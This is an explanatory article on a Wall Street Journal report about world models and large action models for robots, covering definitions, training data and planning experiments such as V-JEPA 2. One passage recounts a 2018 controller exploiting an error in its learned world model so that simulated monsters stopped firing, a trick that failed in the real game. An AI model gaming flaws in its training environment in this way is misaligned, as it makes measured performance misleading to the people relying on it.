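# The Wall Street Journal's August 2026 report on world models for robots

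## What did the Wall Street Journal report?

"AI's Next Big Leap Is Into the Real World" is a late August 2026 article by Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, about using "world models" to control robots. A world model is, roughly, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, usually after some action, such as where a cup will end up if a robot arm pushes it. Mims also called these systems "large action models." He reported that engineers and investors were rushing into them, hoping to do for robotics what ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, did for writing and coding.

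Bioethics.com, which reprinted the headline, the subheading and two paragraphs, dates the article August 24, but it probably came out a little earlier. A Greek version, Reporter.gr's *WSJ* (2026), is timestamped 20:55 on Sunday, August 23, which was early afternoon in New York. Globes' *הקפיצה הגדולה הבאה של הבינה המלאכותית היא אל העולם האמיתי* (2026), a Hebrew translation with the same headline, ran under Mims's name in the Israeli business daily on Monday evening.

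### The claims

Mims's first claim is that engineers and investors are "storming" world models, in the words of the subheading that Globes translated. On the morning of August 24, Fotis Kollias (2026) wrote in *Ρομπότ* ("Robots"), on the Greek news site iefimerida, that billions of dollars were flowing into technologies meant to do for robotics what ChatGPT or Google's Gemini did for text and code. The wording is so close to the Journal's that Kollias was probably working from Mims's article, so Kollias's piece adds little independent confirmation.

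Two earlier reports give Mims better support on this point. In May, Fortune (2026) ran a feature on leading AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who were betting billions on world models. In June, it carried an Associated Press story, *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), about founders who were attracting investors by making the same shift. These reports are evidence of what investors expect, not of what the robots can do.

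The second claim, from the paragraphs on bioethics.com, is that the models train on video games and simulations. This is consistent with the summary by AI Weekly, an aggregator, which centred the article on General Intuition, a start-up that trains models on data from video games. Neither the excerpt nor the summary connects any other company with the article, and neither gives a funding round, a test result or the name of anyone Mims interviewed. Five weeks later, General Intuition raised another $220 million, according to *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026).

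The third claim matters most for robotics. According to the bioethics.com excerpt, these models can in some circumstances navigate and handle objects based on simple instructions. Navigation and handling are different problems, because a robot crossing a room mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot picking up a glass has to touch it in the right place with the right force. The claim would also be true both of a robot that puts a cup on a shelf nine times out of ten in the laboratory where it trained and of one that does so equally often in a stranger's kitchen, which is a far larger achievement. The excerpt leaves out the details needed to tell these cases apart, including which robot it was, how many attempts it made, how many of them worked, and whether the room and the objects were new to it.

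The headline is a flat prediction, but the subheading presents the comparison with ChatGPT as a hope held by engineers and investors. Mims did not report there that robotics had already had such a breakthrough. The comparison could refer to a technical advance, in which a single model trained on a broad body of data handles tasks nobody programmed it for, or to a commercial success, in which millions of people adopt a product within months. A robot company could achieve the technical advance without coming close to the commercial success.

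### What changed in eleven months

Mims had written about world models before, in September 2025. Slashdot's *Researchers (Including Google) are Betting on Virtual 'World Models' for Better AI* preserves that column's main argument, which was that today's AI systems are "book smart" because everything in them comes from available language, images and videos. To go further, they have to become "street smart" by learning from their surroundings and forming a faithful, abstract version of them, much as people and animals do. Developers would need simulations of the world to train such systems.

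The two pieces differ most clearly in their caution about timing and in the people they cover. The 2025 column said world models were "gaining momentum in frontier research" and "could" let technology take on new roles. The August 2026 report says they "can", with the hedge about circumstances, and no longer covers only researchers.

A smaller but perhaps more telling difference is the role of video games. In 2025 Mims used them to explain the idea, comparing the training to learning to drive by playing *Gran Turismo* or to fly with *Microsoft Flight Simulator*. In the 2026 report, at least one well-funded company was using games as training material.

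The shift from "could" to "can" is some evidence of progress, but not much. It reflects one columnist's reading of the field at two moments, with no common test behind it, and robots could already move on instruction in 2025. The newer claim is that models with this kind of training can make them do so. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how a chatbot learns and why the same method is hard to apply to a robot.

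### How a language model learns

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that really did come next and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log *p*(actual next token | the text before it)

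If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69. If it gave it one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to mark the model's answers, because the text already contains the right ones. This made the internet very useful for training, since every page could serve as training material. The model writes by picking a token according to its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

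Five days before the date on Mims's article, the radio programme Science Friday explained how a language model works for a general audience in *Creating ‘world models’ for robots + An AI math shakeup* (2026). It said that the model goes through its training data and guesses the likeliest next word. The model does guess the next word, but it answers using only the parameters left from training, without going through the data. The programme also reported experts' view that such a model will not work well in a machine that has to get around the physical world, such as a warehouse robot, which needs some grasp of the space around it and the things it might bump into.

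Video models have a related problem. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated clip in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then turns into a sofa. The article attributes these errors partly to the models' reliance on prediction. A viewer may not notice a missing collar, but a robot reaching behind furniture will fail to grasp an object that its model no longer includes.

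Fortune wrote in June that language models learn the structure of text, while world models learn the structure of space and time. This is roughly right, though it makes the two sound more separate than they are. Many robots already run on descendants of language models. A glossary for newcomers in *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains that developers start with a model trained on images and text, then adapt it to produce movements.

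### How a robot learns from people

A robot's *policy* is the part of its software that turns sensor readings and an instruction into an action. It is written as a function π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), which gives the probability of each action *a* when the sensor readings are *o* and the instruction is *ℓ*. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, *o* might be two camera images and the current joint angles, *ℓ* the words "put the cup in the sink", and *a* a list of eight numbers, one for each joint and one for the gripper. The policy produces a new list many times a second. It can run on a computer outside the robot. Chelsea Finn, a roboticist at Stanford University, told the reporter of OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) that during a test in an apartment, a workstation there computed the actions and sent them to the robot over the network.

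The most direct way to teach a policy is by demonstration. A person steers the robot by remote control, or by moving a second arm that the robot's arm copies, while a computer records the camera images and every command. Each moment of the recording pairs a situation with what the person did in it. Training can then work much as it does for text, by making the person's actual command more probable. Roboticists call this imitation learning, and its simplest form behaviour cloning.

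Learning from demonstrations has a weakness that matters far less in text. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and a task takes 100 steps. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the robot would take 0.1 wrong steps per task on average. But a mistake moves the arm into a situation that no demonstration covered, so the robot's next command may well be wrong too. If every first mistake ruins all the steps after it, the average rises to about five wrong steps per task. In that worst case, while mistakes are rare, the average grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long has about four times as many wrong steps. Demonstrations of people recovering from errors help a good deal, but somebody has to record them.

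Demonstrations are also scarce. "We don’t have an open internet of robot data," Finn told OPB, so her field often has to collect the data itself, on robots. Recording an hour of demonstration takes a robot and an hour of somebody's time. A hundred operators working eight hours a day for 250 days would record 200,000 hours, but much of it would suit only the robot they used, since commands for a seven-joint arm can't directly control a four-legged robot. Video of people doing chores is plentiful, but it has no action labels, which record the exact control input at each moment. Video games are attractive because the player's button presses can be recorded as action labels along with the picture.

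Finn thought the data problem could be solved, partly because robots can also gain experience by practising on their own. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more doubtful that the gap would close quickly, and pointed out how much data had gone into the rapid improvement of chatbots. That exchange dates from March 2025, but the shortage has persisted. In October 2026, two months after Mims's article, *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) still listed the lack of physical experience among the field's bottlenecks. Lorica was referring to jobs that look almost routine, in which the robot and its workspace stay the same but the packages arrive in different positions or the cable bends differently every time. For each new application, engineers still have to put together the systems for seeing, grasping, planning a movement and recovering from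 errors.

### Simulation and fine-tuning

One way around the shortage is to let the robot practise in a simulator, a program that holds a description of the robot and its surroundings and uses the laws of motion to compute how each command changes them a fraction of a second later. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, and simulated collisions don't damage any hardware. The policy can learn by trial and error. It tries actions, the program scores the outcome, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

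A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's faults. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, a robot that walked well in simulation may slip in reality. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Rigid objects moving through free space are fairly easy to simulate, while cloth, cables and fingertips pressing on a soft package are hard. Lorica notes that simulation reduces physical testing, but that it takes a lot of work to build a simulation that captures the properties that determine success. Video games are also simulations, but they are designed to be fun, and their physics only has to look right to players. World models are appealing because they could learn from recordings how scenes change, so engineers would not have to write the rules by hand.

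The other way to get more from scarce robot data is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers start with the parameters from the first, large round of training and adjust them using the new examples. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way, by taking a model that could continue any text and training it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. This added a tiny amount of data compared with the original text.

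Robot developers want to train in the same way, using plentiful data for the large first round and saving the costly demonstrations for the end. They disagree about what the large round should contain. In NVIDIA's glossary, a vision-language-action model starts from a model of images and text, and a world-action model starts from one that has learned to predict video or how a scene will change. Mims's article adds games and simulations as possible sources. The useful measure for each approach is how much robot data the last step still requires. People could give ChatGPT a new kind of request without anyone retraining it, and a robot that needs fifty new demonstrations for every new kitchen still falls short of that.

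## What is a world model, and is it the same as a large action model?

In the strict sense, a world model predicts what a scene will be like after a given action, while a large action model is a large policy that outputs the action itself. Some systems do both, and some researchers define "world model" broadly enough to cover both. Mims uses the terms as synonyms, which is consistent with that broader definition but not with how General Intuition, the company AI Weekly's summary of the article focuses on, describes its own work.

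### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose a cup stands ten centimetres from the edge of a table, and a robot arm can push it towards the edge either gently or hard. The probabilities below are illustrative.

A world model is a function of the form

*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

which reads "the probability of the next state *s*′, given the current state *s* and the action *a*". The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the cup's position and weight and how slippery the table is. For this cup, the model might give a 2% chance of a fall after a gentle push and a 90% chance after a hard one. It has no preference between the outcomes, and would work just as well for a robot whose job was to break crockery.

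In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, put the same definition into words as "action-conditioned future prediction". Manling Li of Northwestern University divided the job into estimating the current state and predicting how an action will change it. Estimating the state is a problem for a robot because its cameras supply only an observation, *o*. A full cup and an empty one can look identical from the side but slide differently.

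A policy, as explained above, chooses an action *a* from an observation *o* and an instruction *ℓ*:

*p*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Given the instruction "move the cup closer to the edge", the robot's policy might choose the gentle push 80% of the time and the hard one 20%. It can do this without predicting where the cup will end up. If it learned by imitation, it may favour gentle pushes only because the people in the demonstrations did.

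An inverse dynamics model works backwards from a result:

*p*(*a* | *s*, *s*′)

This is "the probability of the action *a*, given the state before and the state after". Suppose the cup was on the table and is now on the floor. A gentle push and a fall occur together 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% of the time, and a hard push and a fall occur together 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so about 92% of falls (18 of every 19.6) follow a hard push. Developers can use such a model to guess the missing action labels in a video, or to turn a picture of the desired result into a command. NVIDIA's guide suggests that working out an action from a known outcome is usually easier than choosing one from an instruction alone, but presents this as a hypothesis that has not yet been tested with clean comparisons.

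A world-action model predicts both things together:

*p*(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

This reads "the probability of the next observation *o*′ and the action *a* together, given the current observation and the instruction". In the cup example, it is a table of four probabilities that add up to 100%.

| | Cup stays on the table | Cup falls |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 78.4% | 1.6% |
| Hard push | 2% | 18% |

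The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting this joint prediction:

*p*(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*, *ℓ*)

*p*(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*a* | *o*, *o*′, *ℓ*)

The top line is a policy multiplied by a world model, provided the camera image shows everything that matters about the cup. The bottom line is a prediction of the coming video multiplied by an inverse dynamics model. In principle, a system that gets the joint prediction right therefore contains all the others.

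Real systems predict more than one step. NVIDIA's guide describes policies that output an "action chunk", a short run of commands, along with the video frames that should follow. Some world-action models generate the video and then derive the actions from it, while others produce both at once. Others start from a pretrained video model but don't generate video while the robot is running. These robots benefit from a world model in training, but in operation they are hard to distinguish from robots with an ordinary policy.

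### Where the two terms coincide

Both names clearly fit Praxis-1, a model from the video-generation company Runway. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), it has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and actions jointly. Runway released the parameters in November for anyone to use, including commercially. The model's launch partners make a legged humanoid for heavy loads, a six-axis industrial arm and a two-armed packing station, so Runway evidently intends it to control robots. NVIDIA's DreamZero is another system of this type. Outside robotics, *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (2025), a *Nature* paper on game design by Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues at Microsoft, had already combined both terms in one name.

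Other systems fit only one of the names. The model in *NitroGen* (2026) is an action model but not a world model. It plays video games, including some it never saw in training, and outputs the player's controls but no picture of what will happen next. Many video generators predict the picture but don't output controls. Vincent Sitzmann, who works on video generators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* that "pixels don't control a robot". Something still has to convert the predicted picture into motor commands.

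General Intuition distinguishes world models from action models. In June, GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* explained that world models predict how environments evolve given actions, while action models "do the opposite" by generating actions from observations. "Opposite" is a little imprecise, since the strict inverse of a world model is an inverse dynamics model, which also takes the result as an input. "We build models that predict actions," said Pim de Witte, the chief executive, and not models that predict pixels.

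The company also builds world models, mainly to train its action models. The World Economic Forum's profile of General Intuition describes world models that provide training environments for its agents, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same plan that October. A customer's robot would then need only the action model, not the world model used to train it.

In June, General Intuition released MIRA, a world model that generates footage of a single video game, as a research demonstration. By late September it was testing a commercial version with a few customers, according to HedgeCo.Net's *General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026). If the tests go well, the company will sell world models as well as action models, but they will still be two products.

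Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm led the round that GamesBeat reported, also distinguished between the terms. He listed language models, multimodal models and world models as things the industry already had, and called large action models "the next big leap". The Journal's headline used nearly the same phrase two months later. Mims may have taken it from the company or its backers, but the phrase is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

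### Competing definitions

Researchers don't agree on what a world model is. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, defines it narrowly. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, he describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". This can be written as *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of the next state *s*′ given the current state *s* and the action *a*.

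LeCun's 2022 plan for an intelligent machine explicitly separates the world model from the policy. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* lists the plan's six modules. The world model is one, and the "actor", which produces the actions, is another. Of the other four, one interprets the surroundings, one scores how good or bad a situation is, one holds short-term memory and one configures the other modules. On this definition, calling a world model a large action model confuses two parts of the same machine.

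Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, uses the term much more broadly, though she complains that it is among the "most overloaded terms in AI today". She sorts world models into three categories by what they do. A *renderer* produces images, such as a view of the cup from across the room. A *simulator* models the underlying state, including the cup's weight and the friction of the table, and computes whether the cup falls. A *planner* takes an observation and a goal and outputs what to do. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief that Li co-wrote for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), adopts the same scheme.

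A planner in this scheme is close to what other people call a policy. A large action model would then be one type of world model, and Mims's wording would be nearly right. But not every world model would be a large action model, because Li's definition also includes renderers, which output no actions.

The HAI brief also gives a general definition, which does not fit neatly with its three categories. Zhang and colleagues describe a world model as a system that "builds and maintains" an internal description of its surroundings and uses it to predict what an action will change. The important addition is "maintains", which they propose testing by having an agent move an object, leave the scene and come back to see whether the object is still where it was left. But they also say a renderer can produce a convincing picture without stable geometry. Such a renderer would fail their test and perhaps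 their definition, even though they list renderers as the most commercially mature kind of world model.

Commercial interest probably explains some of this. The Associated Press noted that people often define the term according to the technology they hope to build. Li's company sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes and which the brief classes as a renderer. LeCun's company is working on models that predict without generating images. That doesn't make either definition wrong, but a claim that "world models" have improved may mean different things depending on who makes it.

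OpenAI called its video generator, Sora, a world simulator. Yunzhu Li disagreed in Live Science, arguing that such models learn from raw video without action labels and generate a whole clip from a prompt, so they can't predict what a different action would have done. In the cup example, a model trained only on video of the robot, with no record of its commands, would learn that the cup falls 19.6% of the time. This average is correct, but it doesn't help the robot choose between a push with a 2% risk and one with a 90% risk.

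However, the distinction is less sharp than Yunzhu Li made it. NVIDIA's glossary counts language as one way of specifying an action, and a prompt such as "the arm shoves the cup hard" should bring a good video model's prediction closer to 90%. That prompt specifies the push, though far less precisely than a list of joint commands would. A lack of action labels in the training data doesn't settle the question either. *Generative Interactive Environments*, the 2024 paper on Google's first Genie model, reports that the model was trained on video without any action labels, yet a user could control it frame by frame through controls it had learned from the video. A better test is whether the finished model accepts an action and changes its prediction accordingly.

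Even more loosely, "world model" can mean the general knowledge of the world that a model picks up from its training data. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the term this way when telling Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", though nobody really understands how it works. This may well be true, but if the term includes language models like ChatGPT, it can't distinguish them from the systems that are supposed to come next.

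### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone reasoning through whether a bridge design would work before building it. In the 1960s AI researchers gave programs internal models of this kind, but for decades these worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules. Engineers in control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, were also writing models of physical systems to control them.

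Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton combined a learned model with trial-and-error learning in a design called Dyna. A Dyna agent takes an action, sees what happens and adjusts its policy. It also records in its model which state the action led to from the current one. Between real steps, it picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and adjusts its policy as if it had taken that action. An agent that takes ten imagined steps for every real one can learn from much less real experience, as long as its model is accurate.

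Live Science traces the modern use of the term to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their system had three parts. One neural network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and a second predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action. The third part, a tiny controller, chose the actions. In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller with only about a thousand parameters entirely inside the system's learned version of a *Doom* level where the player must dodge fireballs, then used it successfully in the actual game.

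In some runs, the controller learned to exploit an error in the model, a problem that still matters. It found a way of moving that stopped the generated monsters from firing at all, but this didn't work in the actual game. Making the generated version more random reduced the problem.

Google's PlaNet and Dreamer systems developed the approach further. In both Dyna and *World Models*, the policy is separate from the world model and trains inside it. General Intuition describes essentially the same set-up. The distinction between policy and world model is therefore more than thirty years old, but the Journal blurs it by treating "large action model" as a synonym for "world model".

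### Pixels, latent space and explicit scenes

World models also differ in how they represent the scene. The three main types predict future images, predict a compressed description of the scene, or build an explicit three-dimensional version of it.

Some world models predict pixels. They receive a few frames and an action, and generate the frames that should follow. This keeps everything the camera can see and lets a person watch the output and spot mistakes, but it is wasteful. In a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, a cup that measures 40 by 40 pixels covers about 0.5% of the picture. A training penalty that treats all pixels alike gives far more weight to the wall and the curtains than to the cup. In Live Science, Manling Li raised the related problem that very little of the picture changes when a person moves a hand.

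Most current video models reduce computation by working on compressed frames. One widely used model, Wan 2.1, turns each block of eight by eight pixels, across four frames, into a single position in a smaller grid, according to NVIDIA's glossary. But the system still has to turn this grid back into a convincing picture, so the grid has to keep visual details such as curtains. Pixel models also tend to lose track of things that go out of view. Zhang and colleagues note that Genie 3, Google's interactive world generator, kept its scenes coherent for only a few minutes when it came out in 2025.

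**Prediction in latent space.** Here an encoder, *E*, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor, *f*, estimates what the list will be after an action. A simple version of the training penalty is

penalty = ‖*f*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*o*′)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted description and the encoder's description of what really came next. The system never has to redraw the picture, so the encoder can drop the curtains and keep the cup's position and speed. LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, works along these lines, and Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies it to robot arms.

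The formula's penalty falls to zero if the encoder gives every image the same description, because the predictor can then always be right. Developers have to add something to the training to prevent this collapse. Even then, the encoder may discard something the robot needs, such as the thin rim of a glass. Yunzhu Li pointed out that such mistakes are harder to find, because a list of numbers is much harder for a person to check than a picture. Ha and Schmidhuber's system was a hybrid that predicted in latent space but used an encoder trained to reproduce the images.

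**Explicit three-dimensional scenes.** World Labs' Marble stores a scene as "splats", small coloured ellipsoids that together look like solid objects. The scene keeps its shape as the viewer moves through it, so a cup is still there when the camera comes back. The design leaves out physics. *This Week in Robotic Learning* calls the result a weightless world, where a visitor can float around but can't push anything. World Labs offers tools for converting splats into meshes, the polygon surfaces that game engines use, and an engine could then add weight and collisions.

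Scientific American describes attempts to add time to such scenes. One system, TeleWorld, updates a four-dimensional model of the scene as it generates video, which should stop a dog's collar from vanishing when it passes behind furniture. This helps with memory, but a robot still can't learn from the model how hard it can push a cup.

Each design has a different weakness for the robot at the table. The pixel model may generate a realistic-looking fall at the wrong moment, the latent model may have dropped the detail that determines whether the cup tips over, and the static scene doesn't show a fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that each type needs its own kind of evaluation.

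### What the models learn from

The Journal's article said that these models, unlike chatbots, learn from video games and simulations "rather than" text, code and images. Information about what the systems train on is incomplete, and some of it comes from weak sources, but the broad picture is clear enough. The Cosmos figure below comes from a personal blog by Surya, and the MIRA figure from an analyst's page, Sacra's *Unified Pretraining for Games and Robotics*. The descriptions of the two robot policies come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is an investor and therefore not neutral.

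| System | Output | Main training material | Mostly games or simulation? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Intuition's action models | Actions | Gameplay clips with the players' actions, from the clip-sharing service Medal | Yes | GamesBeat |
| MIRA (General Intuition) | Game video | 10,000 hours of *Rocket League*, a football game played with cars | Yes | Sacra |
| Cosmos (NVIDIA) | Video | 20 million hours of real-world footage | No | Surya |
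| DreamZero (NVIDIA) | Video and actions | Internet video, then robot data | No | a16z |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | Actions | Internet images and text, then robot data | No | a16z |
| Niantic Spatial's models | Maps and scenes in 3D | More than 30 billion images and 3D scans | No | Fortune |

Only the two General Intuition systems fit the Journal's description. Even Niantic Spatial, which grew out of the technology behind the game *Pokémon Go*, trains on pictures and scans of real places. The Journal appears to have applied a fair description of one company to the whole field.

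"Rather than images" is wrong for all six, since video is a sequence of images. "Rather than text" is wrong for π0, which builds on a model trained on text and pictures, and doubtful for the video models. According to NVIDIA's guide, current video models typically learn from clips paired with written descriptions, and this link between words and visible change is a large part of their appeal for robotics. Code matters less to most of these systems, though Google's Gemini Robotics builds on Gemini, a general model that also writes programs.

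The need for action labels is a more useful contrast with chatbots. The first Genie had more than 200,000 hours of gaming video but no labels, so it had to infer what the controls did. MIRA had a twentieth as much, but Sacra says General Intuition's data records which button press caused which outcome. De Witte told GamesBeat that the company's models need 10 to 100 times less data than the largest chatbots, partly because the data is so useful. That is a chief executive's estimate, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' judgement that recordings of actions and their results are the field's scarcest input.

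Like robot demonstrations, the labels tie a model to a particular body. Yunzhu Li expects world models to remain application-specific for now because their action data comes from one kind of arm, drone or person, though many researchers hope eventually to build a single model that works for all of them.

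## How can a robot choose actions by predicting their results?

A robot can plan with a world model by predicting the results of many possible actions just before it moves and choosing the best one. It can also practise beforehand inside the model's predictions, which leaves it with an ordinary policy. Planning has let real robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories that were new to the model, but the arms took seconds to choose each action and the tasks were short. In 2022, a robot learned to walk by practising with a world model. The latest system of this kind has mined diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, but its published tests did not include a physical robot.

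### Planning one action at a time

Suppose someone gives the robot a photograph of the result they want. Planning then works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, *z*, and the photograph into another list, *z*ᵍ.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, each *T* steps long. *T* is the planning horizon.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the list of numbers after the first action, then uses that prediction to work out the effect of the second action, and so on to the end.
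4. The planner scores each sequence by how close its predicted final list comes to *z*ᵍ.
5. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
6. The camera takes a new picture, and the procedure starts again.

Engineers call this loop model-predictive control, and oil refineries were using it decades ago with hand-written equations in place of a learned model. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to robot arms at Meta. Their planner looks for the actions that minimise

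‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ; *s*, *z*) − *z*ᵍ‖₁

where *P* is the world model's prediction after the last action in the sequence and *s* is the arm's current position. The double bars with a small 1 mean that the planner takes the difference between each pair of numbers in the two lists, ignores the minus signs and adds up the results. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular task, so the same model can work towards any goal that fits in a photograph.

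For example, a gripper might need to move 10 cm in two steps. The planner proposes the sequences (3, 3), (5, 5) and (8, 4), in centimetres. The world model predicts that the gripper will move exactly as far as each command specifies, which gives end points of 6, 10 and 12 cm. These are 4, 0 and 2 cm from the goal, so the planner picks (5, 5).

But the real gripper covers only 80% of each commanded move. If the robot carries out the whole plan without taking another picture, it moves 4 cm twice and stops at 8 cm. If it takes a new picture after the first step, it finds 6 cm left, commands a 6 cm move, covers 4.8 cm of it and ends at 8.8 cm. A third step would bring it to 9.76 cm. The model still overestimates how far the gripper will move, but each new picture shows where the gripper is, so each step planned from one removes 80% of the remaining distance. However, replanning can't undo a first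 action that knocks the cup off the table.

Three proposals are enough for a gripper that moves along a line. Each action in Meta's system has seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), so nearly all random proposals would be poor. The planner improves them with the cross-entropy method. It draws each number from a bell curve, scores the sequences and keeps the best few. It then moves the centre of each curve to the average of those few, sets the width to match their spread, and draws again. After several rounds, the planner uses the centres of the curves as its plan.

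In the gripper example, keeping the best two sequences, (5, 5) and (8, 4), would give new centres of 6.5 and 4.5 cm. That plan would reach a predicted 11 cm, worse than the best proposal from the first round. A tiny sample can easily lead to a poor plan, so Meta's planner drew 800 proposals in each of ten rounds.

### V-JEPA 2 on real arms

Meta published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. In the first stage of training, the model learned to predict the encoder's description of hidden parts of video clips. This stage used more than a million hours of internet video and about a million images, with no record of anyone's actions.

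The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, producing V-JEPA 2-AC (AC stands for "action-conditioned"). The video came from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering Franka arms, a common laboratory model, by remote control. Assran and colleagues call these recordings "unlabeled" because the researchers ignored what the task was and whether it succeeded. But the recordings include the arm's position at every frame, and the researchers used the change in position from one frame to the next as the action label. Training therefore still required action labels, but only about one hour of labeled video for every 16,000 hours of internet video.

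The team tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and collected no new training data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the team fine-tuned it on all of Droid. Both systems received goals as images. The table gives the average over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

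| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. The goal images differed between tasks and there were few trials, so small differences between rows mean little. The model had to work out from a single camera which way the arm would move, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

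Assran and colleagues also planned with a version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, that they had fine-tuned on Droid. On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many proposals. Each prediction therefore took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 with V-JEPA 2-AC, a factor of 150. The pick-and-place task allowed 18 actions, so the planning alone would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos never placed a cup or a box, but it had far fewer proposals to choose from, so the test is better evidence of how slow video prediction is than of how good the predictions are.

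### Looking further ahead

In the timed comparison, each plan covered a single action. V-JEPA 2-AC could still complete a longer task because the researchers had, in effect, done the long-range planning by giving it three goal images for each pick-and-place trial. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination and the third showed it in place. The system worked towards the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

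*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, an April 2026 paper by researchers at Meta and several universities, shows how much this helped. When the robot had only the final image, V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate at picking up and placing objects was 0%. To move a cup, the arm has to fetch it first, which can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that always picks the action with the most immediate improvement won't do this.

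Planning further ahead should solve the problem, but Assran and colleagues give two reasons why it is difficult. Errors build up because the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If every step made the existing error 20% larger, an error of 1 mm would grow to 6 mm after ten steps and 38 mm after twenty. A new picture corrects the starting point, but the planner still has to choose its next action using an unreliable forecast. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options per action, there are ten possible plans for one step and ten billion for ten steps.

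The 2026 paper's solution, HWM, plans at two levels. A second world model learns to predict over longer stretches from recordings of up to four seconds. Each of its actions, called a "macro-action", is a list of four numbers that summarises a run of ordinary commands. The upper-level planner uses this model to find a rough route to the final image. The first predicted state on that route becomes the ordinary planner's goal, so the extra goal images are no longer needed.

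With two levels, the success rate from a single image rose from 0% to 70% for cups and 60% for boxes, in 50 trials with each. On drawer tasks, it rose from 30% to 70%. The lower level used the same design and training data as the single-level planner, so the comparison is a fair test of the extra level. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 68% of the time with cups and 36% with boxes when given written instructions.

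The second level helped the planner reach more distant goals, but its success rate still fell with distance. In a simulated task, the planner had to push a T-shaped block into position. As the researchers increased the distance between start and goal from 25 to 50 and then 75 time steps, the single-level planner's success rate fell from 84% to 55% and then 17%. The two-level planner's rate fell from 89% to 78% and then 61%.

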